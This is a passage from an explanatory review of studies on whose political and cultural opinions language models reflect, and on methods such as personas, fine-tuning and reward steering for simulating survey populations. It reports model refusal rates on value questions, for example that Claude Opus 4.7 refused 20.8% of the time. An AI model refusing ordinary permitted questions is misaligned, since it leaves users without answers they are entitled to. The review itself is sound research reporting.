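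Differences in the makeup of each country's population, such as Sweden having more graduates than Bulgaria, explain little of the differences between countries. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, and the countries remained almost as far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. A person's country alone predicted their score at least as well as 15 other characteristics combined.

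This changed when the researchers looked only at 21 questions about abstract values, which describe an imaginary person and ask how similar the respondent is to that person. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country then explained much less than the other characteristics did. Two people may both say they value tradition and still disagree about a law, depending on their country's politics. Whether a model's answers seem closer to those of a nation or a social class therefore depends partly on which questions the researcher chose.

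Wightman and colleagues suggest that traditional views account for much of the religious gap. Most models either refuse to answer the questions on gender equality and same-sex couples or answer in favour of equal rights. Refusals also limit the comparison, because the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer. Most of these were on controversial topics or particular institutions, where the gaps between groups may well be larger. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the time and Mistral Large 0.8%.

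The overall scores are less informative than the gaps, because a model can raise its score by choosing the middle of the scale. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.745, and GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest, 0.581. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to choose the middle, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that its values are much closer to those of Europeans. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over five options. A model that always chooses the middle one is 1.2 steps away from them on average and scores 0.76, while a model that always chooses an end is 2 steps away and scores 0.60. That difference of 0.16 is almost as large as the one between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, even though neither model's answers depend on what people think. Wightman and colleagues found that people's tendency to give extreme answers does not explain their main results about groups, though it may contribute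 to some of them, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large.

### Left, right or neither

*PoliticsBench*, a benchmark from March 2026, runs eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scores their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of the models scored between 19 and 39, including Claude at 24.8, Gemini at 28.4 and GPT at 29.1. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not significantly different from zero.

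In a much larger study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants made 208,152 evaluations of 1,600 replies from frontier models to 200 political prompts collected from Reddit users. The study treats a reply as neutral if the two sides approve of it about equally. On average, liberals approved of the default replies more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. The lean again varied by issue, and on a few issues most of the models leaned conservative. Approval is a broader judgment than agreement, since a conservative might dislike a reply for its tone or for what it omits. But this test doesn't force the model to pick an option, so multiple-choice questions can't be the only cause of the liberal lean.

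In Switzerland, the result depended on whether the models answered a questionnaire or voted on actual proposals. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave models the questions from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and then asked them to vote in 48 past referendums. The models looked more progressive on the questionnaire. In the referendums, most of them were closest to the centrist Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP, not to the Social Democrats and Greens. Claude was closest to the Green Liberals on both tests.

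GPT-5.4 agreed with the Swiss public on 47 of the 48 referendums. This may reflect memorization rather than shared opinion, because the outcomes were public and may have been in its training data. Grok agreed with the public on 29, but it voted no 45 times. These figures imply that a voter who always voted no would have matched between 26 and 32 of the outcomes, so we can learn very little from Grok's score about whether it shares Swiss opinion. The study attributes Grok's votes to an aversion to change rather than to ideology.

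Models also don't always take a side when they have the choice. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined the texts that six models wrote by default about 107 propositions from the Swedish election of 2026. Most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of them, while most of Grok's were supportive on 50 and most of DeepSeek's on 38. The propositions come from both left and right, so this tendency to support them is not a political position. It may partly reflect how the propositions were worded and selected, but a user who asks for a text about a proposal may still get an argument for it.

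### Reward models and the American South

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 of the OpinionQA questions. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high in agreement, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. These results don't support the explanation that aligned models lean towards liberal and educated opinions because developers' reward models favour them.

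A reward model scores answers instead of choosing one, so Elle had each model score every option. Elle then turned the scores into shares with *softmax*, the formula from the previous section that gives an option with reward r a share proportional to e^r, and used the alignment score to compare the shares with each group's answers.

Softmax depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, and different reward models use different scales. For this reason, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, refuse to compare raw score differences across models. Suppose two reward models rank three answers in the same order, but the second model's scores are ten times as large. Suppose also that one group of people splits 40/30/30 over the answers and another splits 80/15/5.

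| Scores | Shares after softmax | Alignment with the 40/30/30 group | Alignment with the 80/15/5 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 39%, 32%, 29% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 12, 10, 9 | 84%, 11%, 4% | 0.65 | 0.97 |

A developer could train exactly the same language model with either reward model, by making the penalty for moving away from the starting model ten times as strong for the second. So although the first reward model seems to represent the divided group and the second the united one, we can't tell from the alignment scores alone whose opinions a reward model would pass on.

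Elle shows that the overall level of alignment depends mainly on the reward model, and therefore relies on the ranking of the groups, which was fairly consistent across the seven reward models. The average rank correlation was 0.67 for all groups, 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties. It was only 0.42 for education, so the finding about people with less formal education is among the less consistent ones. But if most of the reward models spread their shares fairly evenly across the answers, they will rank the groups similarly because they will all match the groups whose own answers are most evenly spread, such as people on low incomes. Comparing the results for each group with a uniform guess would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for this.

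The conflict with OpinionQA has other possible causes. OpenAI did not use any of the seven reward models to train the models in that study, and the reward models it did use may have had different leanings. The seven also learned to judge whole replies to users' requests, and a survey option such as "A somewhat good thing" is an odd reply. Finally, a trained model's answers depend partly on its starting model, so if the starting model already favours liberal answers, the trained model may too, even with a neutral reward model.

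The age of Elle's reward models is a less convincing explanation, because they are newer than the OpenAI models in OpinionQA, which already had the liberal lean. They may well still differ from the reward models behind GPT-5.5, since most date from 2023 and none has more than 13 billion parameters.

I expect that the conversion of scores into shares explains most of the disagreement, and another result is consistent with this. Fulay and co-authors (2024) compared the scores that reward models gave to matched left-wing and right-wing statements, and found a left-leaning bias in open reward models. Their comparison depends only on which score is higher, so the scale doesn't matter. Christian and colleagues note that Fulay and co-authors left the source of the bias an open question.

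Any single label for a reward model's views may be too simple. Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined five leading reward models in depth and found that they gave higher scores to sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but also to sentences that matched stereotypes about gender and occupation. These tendencies cancelled out when the categories were combined, so the models appeared almost unbiased. Across 24 models, those that did better on RewardBench, a standard test of quality, avoided racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) but not gender stereotypes (−0.37).

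### Raters

The most obvious possible source of these preferences is the people who compared answers during post-training. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* notes that the groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's models resemble the raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of those models. The raters were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. Almost none were over 65, and all the models tested on OpinionQA represented people over 65 poorly.

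That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because the base models, which no rater influenced, also represented people over 65 poorly. For base models, the uneven spread of older people's answers may be enough to explain the poor match. The resemblance in education is a more plausible cause, though a young graduate in Southeast Asia may not share the politics of an American liberal.

OpenAI also instructed the raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, not to give their political opinions. Raters' politics could still influence what they consider harmful or true. Because the instructions apply to every rater, they could also give a model a political lean even if the developer hired a perfectly representative sample of Americans. To separate the raters' influence from that of the instructions, someone would have to train the same base model several times, changing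 only one of the two each time.

### The base model

Christian and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the base model, holding the comparisons fixed. They studied two broad kinds of value that psychologists distinguish. *Agency* concerns individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and *communion* concerns relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

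The first test used ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The prompts were 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if it reflects values and not just a general tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten highest-scoring replies included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

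The researchers found the same difference in the language models underneath, both before and after post-training. They also treated the gap between two language models as a reward. If training with a reward r turns a model with probabilities π₁ into one with probabilities π₂, the formula from the previous section can be turned round to recover the reward:

r(y) = b ln(π₂(y) / π₁(y)) + a constant.

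We can therefore ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The researchers scored each word or fragment by the difference between the two models' log probabilities, weighted by the average of their probabilities so that extremely rare fragments would not dominate. As an answer for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap was generally larger for larger models.

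Finally, they trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training and then narrowed. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. When they varied the amount of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and for them 100,000 comparisons were not enough. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's training method was designed to preserve features of the base model.

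This is the clearest causal evidence about any of the possible sources. It also means that the base model can influence the result twice, as the starting point of training and through the reward model. It doesn't explain the political lean, since agency and communion are not the same as left and right, and the experiments used one-word replies and small models. But they show that a value in the base model can survive training on human comparisons, so a political opinion could too.

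### Feedback from other models

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to compare answers. If such a model leans liberal, the models trained on its judgments may acquire that lean, even if no person with those views took part. In the Swiss study, models from different developers gave the same answer to 92.3% of the Smartvote questions on average, while politicians from the same party agreed on 88.6%. The models could agree this much because they learned from one another.

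But the models may also be alike because their developers used much the same internet text or made similar decisions about what an assistant should say. The study suggests that optimisation reduces political variety. Elle's results offer a small test of AI feedback, because one of the seven reward models, Starling, learned from comparisons made by an AI system. It ranked the social groups in much the same order as the others. But if the ranking mostly reflects flat shares, this doesn't tell us much about AI feedback either.

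### Developers' written rules

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and use these documents in training. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against written principles, so those principles can directly affect the comparisons.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares Claude's role to that of a mediator or civil servant who serves people on all sides. Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. In its Model Spec, first published in 2024, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view and not pursue an agenda of their own. On controversial topics, they should describe the significant positions fairly, with particular attention to those that reliable evidence supports.

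Some of the behaviour in the tests fits these rules. GPT usually wrote balanced texts about the Swedish propositions, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of the requests in the European study. Liberals approve more of both companies' models, although neither document prescribes liberal opinions. One reason may be that developers require balance only on questions they consider open. If a developer treats equal rights for gay people as settled, its model will disagree with Europeans who think otherwise, and hiring different raters would not change that. Whether this is bias depends on whether one thinks the question should be open.

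A developer's decisions appear to have a large effect on a model's political lean. Grok was the only model without a liberal lean in both *PoliticsBench* and the study of balanced approval, although xAI presumably trained it on much of the same public text that its competitors used. The tests don't show which decision made the difference, since raters, examples, written rules and instructions added to each conversation could all have this effect.

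### Do the answers reveal anything stable?

Röttger and co-authors (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, that a model's score on a political questionnaire may describe the prompt as much as the model. Many studies had measured models' politics with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, and had forced the models to choose one of its options. Röttger and co-authors found that the answers changed when they stopped forcing a choice, forced it with different wording, or paraphrased the statements. The models took different positions again when asked to write freely about the same topics.

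Later work supports the objection. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and introduces a new benchmark. One study it discusses, STONIC, gave open models a standard values questionnaire and also asked them to complete descriptions of everyday situations. The typical correlation between a model's value rankings on the two tasks was only 0.04. In another study, the correlation between models' expressed values and their behaviour in a donation task was below 0.3. When GPT-4 could answer six dilemmas from the CDEval benchmark freely, it favoured neither side in five of them.

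Grok, for example, voted no in 45 of 48 Swiss referendums but mostly argued for 50 of the 107 Swedish propositions, more than any other model. When the Swiss researchers gave it the full text of the proposals, its share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25%, though this increase was based on only a few changed votes. Grok can therefore appear to support or oppose political change, depending on the test.

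Comparisons between models can be stable even when their scores are not. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models dilemmas with two defensible options and placed them on two scales that sociologists use to compare cultures, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Changing the topic or the role a model was playing could move its score by more than 20% of the scale. But the models stayed in broadly the same order, which also held for the 11 models they tested in Russian and with a different level of randomness. This would justify saying that one model is more secular than another, but not that a model has the values of a Swede, because that depends on the score itself.

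Another reply is that researchers can measure consistency, which differs between models. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77% of the questions the same way all 20 times, while DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15%. When Wightman and colleagues repeated their analysis with this variation included, the differences between social groups remained, although the overall scores moved considerably. This answers only part of the objection, because repeating a question in the same words doesn't test for sensitivity to wording.

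Elle proposes testing reward models to avoid the problem, since they can't refuse or go off topic. In a check on one survey question, changes in format did not affect how the reward models ranked the answers. But Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that wording had a large effect on a different task, in which reward models had to prefer a morally acceptable action to an unacceptable one. One of the largest models, with 70 billion parameters, was right 39.4% of the time with their usual prompt and 99.6% of the time when the prompt stated what kind of answer to prefer. Reward models are therefore also sensitive to wording, at least on some tasks.

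The best way to check whether a model's apparent preferences come from the questionnaire format is to use tests that resemble what people do with assistants. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* collected real users' prompts and asked people from both political sides to judge free-text replies. Most models leaned liberal there, as they did in role-play and surveys, so the lean is unlikely to come from the questionnaire format alone. It is much less certain exactly whom a model resembles. In the Swiss study, most models moved from the left to the centre when the researchers replaced general questions with actual votes, and there is no reason to treat either test as the better measure of what the models prefer by default.

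## Can a model be made to answer as a particular group would?

A model's default answers match some groups better than others, mostly because of how developers trained it. A researcher who wants the answers of Jordanians or Republicans therefore has to steer the model towards them. Simple ways of doing this often work poorly. In SimBench, naming a group lowered the scores of all five models tested, and telling models where Chileans stood politically made their predictions of Chileans' policy choices worse. Other methods give the model more data, from a few of the group's past answers to tens of thousands of survey results.

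### Naming the group

A persona prompt needs no data about the group except its name. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of naming a country to four frontier models. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language, such as Jordan in Arabic. In one prompt, they had the user say "I am from Jordan". In another, they told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, and in a third, they asked how it thought someone from Jordan would answer. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and the country's real answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

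| Model | No country named | "I am from ..." | "Answer as if ..." | "How would someone ..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, which performed about the same with all three prompts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better with the forecast than with the persona in all 13 combinations, though Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions. Jais, an Arabic model built for the region, moved away from the real answers on average when asked for a forecast, while all four larger models moved towards them.

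However, the scoring favours forecasts. The study collected 21,008 answers, exactly one for each model, prompt, question and country, so each distance compares a single answer with a whole population. In the town where residents split 50/30/20 over traffic noise, the best possible single answer is 0.35 away from the population on this scale. A faithful simulation of a random resident would average 0.41, because it would sometimes give the less common answers. The results show that models are better at finding a typical answer when asked to predict one, but not which prompt would produce the right spread of answers over many replies.

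Small changes in a persona prompt can also matter more than the choice of group. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of describing American groups to Llama 3 70B. When the prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers on OpinionQA was 0.138. When the prompt told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, the distance was 0.209, worse than the 0.178 of a uniform guess.

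### Showing the model past answers

If a survey has already covered the group, a researcher can put some of its results in the prompt without changing the model itself. For each new question, Suh and colleagues picked the five most similar earlier questions and showed the model how the group's answers to them were divided. The model then wrote out percentages for the new question.

The examples did not clearly help. Across four models and two sets of unseen questions, they gave a smaller distance than the best persona prompt in only two of eight comparisons. For Llama 3 70B on OpinionQA, the distance rose from 0.138 to 0.166. This is surprising because the examples contain real information about the group. Perhaps answers to five related questions are little help in predicting the answer to the new one unless the model can work out how the questions are connected.

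Imam's prompts for the Claude models also contained worked examples, but those prompts included the national answer to the question being tested. Examples also don't help with a group that nobody has surveyed.

### Training on survey results

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a chosen dataset. Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from published American polls. Its training part has 3,229 Pew Research Center questions and records how various social groups answered each one. Given a question and a group, such as people living in the South, the model assigns a probability to each answer. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q), where P is the share of the group that chose each answer and Q is the probability the model assigned to it. Like ordinary text prediction, this pushes the model to cover the whole range of answers.

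The table gives average Wasserstein distances for Llama 3 70B on questions not in its fine-tuning data. The second set of questions comes from a different institution's survey, the General Social Survey.

| Method | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Five past answers | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Best persona prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
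| Fresh sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row shows the limit set by sampling error. On OpinionQA, the persona prompt closes about 27% of the gap between a uniform guess and this limit, and fine-tuning closes 57%. Suh and colleagues report that the gains extend to groups left out of the training data.

Training data seems to matter. Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, a method that trains separate models on text from different communities and has another model combine their replies. Its distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, far worse than that of a uniform guess. Community text shows what some members choose to write about, while a survey records how a sample of the whole group divides on a particular question.

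A model can reduce its distance from a group's answers without learning what distinguishes that group from others. Most groups within a country answer most questions in similar ways, so a model could do well by learning how Americans answer polls and ignoring which group it was asked to answer as. A study of countries tested for this possibility.

### Swapping the countries

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned seven models on the World Values Survey in much the same way. They trained on 46 countries and held out 8 African countries, 11 countries with medium GDP, and a block of questions, so they could test new countries, new questions, and both together. As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with another chosen at random, but still compared the model's answers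 with the original country's survey responses.

Fine-tuning one post-trained version of Llama 3 raised its average similarity to the real answers (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) from 0.613 to 0.823. With the wrong country in the prompt, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.786, so more than four fifths of the improvement remained. The model had mostly learned how answers to such questions tend to be distributed in any country.

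The base version of the same Llama 3 scored 0.765 before fine-tuning and 0.812 after it. It began far ahead of the post-trained version, but the two ended up close together. Much of the post-trained version's large gain probably came from recovering the spread that post-training had removed, which required no knowledge of particular countries.

The right country did help, but less on new questions:

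| Test of post-trained Llama 3 | Before fine-tuning | After, wrong country | After, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

The model had never trained on these countries, so the differences between the last two columns are evidence that it can apply information about a country to a survey question. The differences are about 0.055 on familiar questions but only 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones, for which a researcher would most want a simulation. Cao and colleagues also found that the predictions of every model, fine-tuned or not, varied less between countries than people's real answers do, and they advise against using any of these models to simulate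 survey results today.

### Rewarding the right shares

In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer as one respondent at a time, whereas fine-tuning on shares treats a group as a unit. The prompt lists up to 12 facts about a real person, such as age, religion and party, and the model writes eight answers to a question. The model receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the person's own.

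This reward alone would teach the model always to give the likeliest answer. Ma and colleagues therefore added a second reward based on the groups the person belongs to. Suppose 30% of Republicans gave a certain answer, but the simulated Republicans have been giving it 50% of the time. Another reply with that answer then earns 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. An answer that the simulated Republicans give too rarely earns a positive reward. (For answers on a scale, the method uses running totals, as the Wasserstein distance does.)

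A small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on 174 OpinionQA questions and tested on 65 new ones. The last column of the table shows how well the model reproduces the ways each group's answers differ from the overall answers, measured as the correlation between the model's differences and those of real people.

| Method | Individual answers right | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
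| Everyone's real shares, whatever the group | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| No further training | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on shares | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Reward for accuracy and shares | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |

The first row is only a reference, because it uses the real answers to the test questions. It has the lowest divergence in the table even though it treats all groups alike. Fine-tuning on shares, the method used for SubPOP, has the next-lowest divergence but loses most of the group differences that the untrained model had. The SubPOP models may not have the same fault, because most of them were larger and their prompts named one group at a time. But the average distances that Suh and colleagues report could not have revealed it if they did.

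The combined reward reduced the divergence by 14.6% compared with the accuracy reward alone, with almost no loss of accuracy. On questions from the training data, the reduction was 34.5%. The improvement is modest, and the divergence is still nearly three times that of fine-tuning on shares. Fine-tuning is the better choice for someone who only needs a national result, but the rewards are better for comparing groups. Ma and colleagues tested one model on one American dataset and no new populations, so we don't yet know whether the method works for groups the model hasn't been trained on.

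### Steering the judge

Developers could also steer the reward model so that it prefers what a particular user or country would prefer. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether describing the user in the prompt is enough. They built 288 user profiles by combining real people's survey answers with style preferences, such as whether replies should be warm or cold, long or short. GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies that differed in the values they expressed, their style or both. Two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges then had to choose the reply that suited the user.

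With the full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. Even so, the difference shows that finding the relevant statements in a long profile is itself difficult, so a longer profile is not necessarily better.

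When one reply had the right values and the other the right style, and the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, the models favoured style by almost 33 percentage points. The bias remained when each profile had four statements of each kind, so the profiles' length doesn't fully explain it. A religious user who likes short replies might therefore get a short secular one. Without any profile, the models preferred secular replies. Unlike Elle's ranking of social groups, this result doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. But the replies and the correct choices were synthetic, so the 75% measures consistency with a constructed profile, not agreement with a living person.

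Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used real choices. In the PRISM dataset, people from many countries talk to language models and score the replies. For each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two replies the country's participants would score higher. They started from a general reward model and compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, which has two steps:

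1. Drop the pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's participants, since these teach nothing specific to the country.
2. Give the remaining pairs less weight the more strongly the general model disagrees. If it scores the participants' favourite lower by 1 point, the pair has a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37. If the difference is 3 points, the weight is 0.05.

With a small general model from the OpenAssistant project, accuracy on new users from the same countries was 58.6% before training, 62.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.4% with the new method. Training made little difference to the larger Tülu 3 reward model, which scored 62.6% before training, 62.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 61.8% with the new method and 63.0% with only the second step. The choice between two replies depends on much besides culture, and a dataset with only a few dozen participants from some countries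 may contain too little cultural information for a good reward model to learn.

A further test on GlobalOpinionQA looks more impressive, with average similarity to the countries' survey answers rising from 83.0% to 89.7%. But Oh and colleagues ran it only for four countries where their method had already done best, and Australia's score fell slightly. They also had to convert reward scores into shares, as Elle did, so training might have improved the match partly by changing the scale of the scores.

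### When the description decides too much

A persona lists a few facts about someone, and real people who share those facts still disagree. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how much of this disagreement remains in a simulation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. For each description, the models answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had also answered.

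On a scale where the variance of the real answers is 1, the facts in the description account for 0.192. The other 0.808 comes from differences between people who fit the same description, including some careless answers. On the same scale, the description accounts for 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*, because the description determines the model's answer much more than it determines a person's.

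Models exaggerate the importance of some facts about a person more than others. Personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition, account for about a third of the predictable part of people's answers, but more than half of it in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The models tend to rely on whichever fact is closest in meaning to the question.

This explains how the same simulated people can do well on one test and badly on another. Their answers correlate at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with an estimate of the average answer for people of that description, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. But the simulated answers correlate at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the individuals being simulated. Even a perfect estimate of the average would reach only 0.44 on this second test, so most of the shortfall comes from what the description leaves out.

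Repeating a prompt does not reproduce the differences between real people with the same description. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation between those people. Hiding the three most influential facts from the models cut the variation due to the description by about half, but their answers then depended on some of the remaining facts. When the researchers hid only the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place in 13 of the 15 questions.

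Another remedy is to widen the answers afterwards. The usual way is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely. On a scale with numbered answers, this also pulls the average towards the middle. Suppose a model divides its answers 2/8/20/60/10 over a five-point scale, with an average of 3.68. At a temperature of 2, the share of the most common answer falls from 60% to 39%, but the average also falls to 3.43. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, correct this by making the new shares proportional to

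p_k^(1/T) · e^(b·k),

where p_k is the model's original share for answer k, T is the temperature, and b is whatever number restores the original average. In the example, the average returns to 3.68 and the most common answer has a share of 43%. They chose T from other questions and found that the spread on the test question came much closer to the human one.

The correction adds the right amount of disagreement but assigns it to people at random. That is enough to estimate how a country divides on a single question, but not to predict which of two similar people holds which view.

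### Groups as others see them

Over-determination would do less harm if the model's idea of a typical member were accurate. Wedgwood and colleagues cite a warning by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) that models used in place of human participants can misportray identity groups (get their views wrong, for instance by giving an outsider's picture of them) and flatten them (ignore the differences between their members). Training text does little to prevent either problem because, as Suh and colleagues point out, it rarely connects an opinion with the group its author belongs to. When given the name of a group, a model may therefore draw on what other people have written about it.

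The results for countries fit this explanation. Naming a country helped most with religion, where almost anyone could guess that Jordanians are more devout than Britons. It helped much less with trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that people in China reported, and it predicted that Argentinians and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, when they were less optimistic. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, the forecasting prompt moved Qwen's answers further from the real ones. Its default answers were probably already close to those countries' views, so a broad national stereotype would make them worse.

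Abels and colleagues tried to replace the stereotype with information from the group itself. They took real respondents' answers to the survey questions behind a well-known map of cultural values and turned each person's answers into a short description. The models then answered other survey questions once for each description, and the researchers averaged these answers. They tested this for ten countries chosen mostly for their unusual values, with models that included versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.

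For most combinations of model and country, prompts with a written description of a person's values predicted the country's average answers better than prompts with the country's name or demographic facts. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts had been least accurate. Adding the person's nationality to the description helped little, so the description seems to have already given the models most of the useful information in the country's name. Written descriptions also worked better than a list of the person's past answers.

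The method needs survey data from the country, so it can't be used for a population that nobody has surveyed. It also depends on a kind of information that models already overuse, according to Suchecki and Florès. Value descriptions can correct a country's average and still make each simulated person too predictable. Before correction, the answers in this study varied more than those produced with country prompts, but much less than people's.

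Another approach is to train a model on what members of a group write. OpinionGPT is a small model with separate versions trained on Reddit forums where, for example, Germans or older people answer questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared it with Phi-3, the model it was built on, when Phi-3 was prompted to answer as a member of each group. For eight of ten groups, the distribution of OpinionGPT's answers was closer to the World Values Survey. Persona prompts often produced a single stereotyped answer, while OpinionGPT tended to overstate the disagreement within a group. OpinionGPT did less well for older people and people from the Middle East, perhaps because few of them write on Reddit.

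### Losing the connections between answers

A simulation can also match the shares for every question and still get the connections between questions wrong. Williams and colleagues measured these connections at the group level by calculating, for each pair of questions, whether simulated groups that score high on one also score high on the other. They then compared these correlations with those among real groups.

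Two random halves of the real respondents gave almost identical patterns, with a correlation of 0.999. Persona prompts reached 0.158 and OpinionGPT only 0.090, although its shares were better. Combining the questions into 12 topics raised the correlation for persona prompts to 0.240 but lowered OpinionGPT's to −0.018, no better than chance. OpinionGPT's separate versions may have diverged, so that their errors on different questions no longer followed a common pattern.

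The researchers drew 500 separate answers to each question, so no simulated person completed the whole survey. The correlations are based on the averages of ten groups and don't show whether one simulated person's answers are consistent with each other. Phi-3 is also a very small model by current standards.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026) model how one person's answers to different questions are related in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*. They train one model to predict the share of respondents who give each answer to a question, and another to fill in whole questionnaires, with each answer based on the earlier ones. The second model roughly reproduces the relationships between answers but predicts the shares less accurately. They therefore leave the answers in its questionnaires unchanged and adjust how often each questionnaire appears until the shares match those from the first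 model.

For example, suppose the second model completes 100 questionnaires that ask, yes or no, whether people are happy and whether they are satisfied with life. It answers yes to both questions for 40 people, no to both for 40, and yes to only one for 20, split evenly, so 50% are happy and 50% are satisfied. If the first model predicts 60% for each question, the method changes the counts to about 50 people with two yeses, 30 with two noes, and 10 of each mixed kind. Both shares are now 60%, and 80 people still give the same answer to both questions. If we had drawn the two answers separately, only 52 would have.

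Huang and colleagues tested this on a set of questions about personal values and on a survey of teachers. They checked *Cronbach's alpha*, a standard measure of how closely people's answers to related questions correlate. On the values questions, when both the countries and the questions were new, one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, had an average error in alpha of 0.378 when it answered each question separately and 0.078 with the combined method. Both methods were equally accurate at predicting the share of people who gave each answer to a single question. With only 1,000 real questionnaires for training, the combined method's error in alpha on new questions was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for separate answers.

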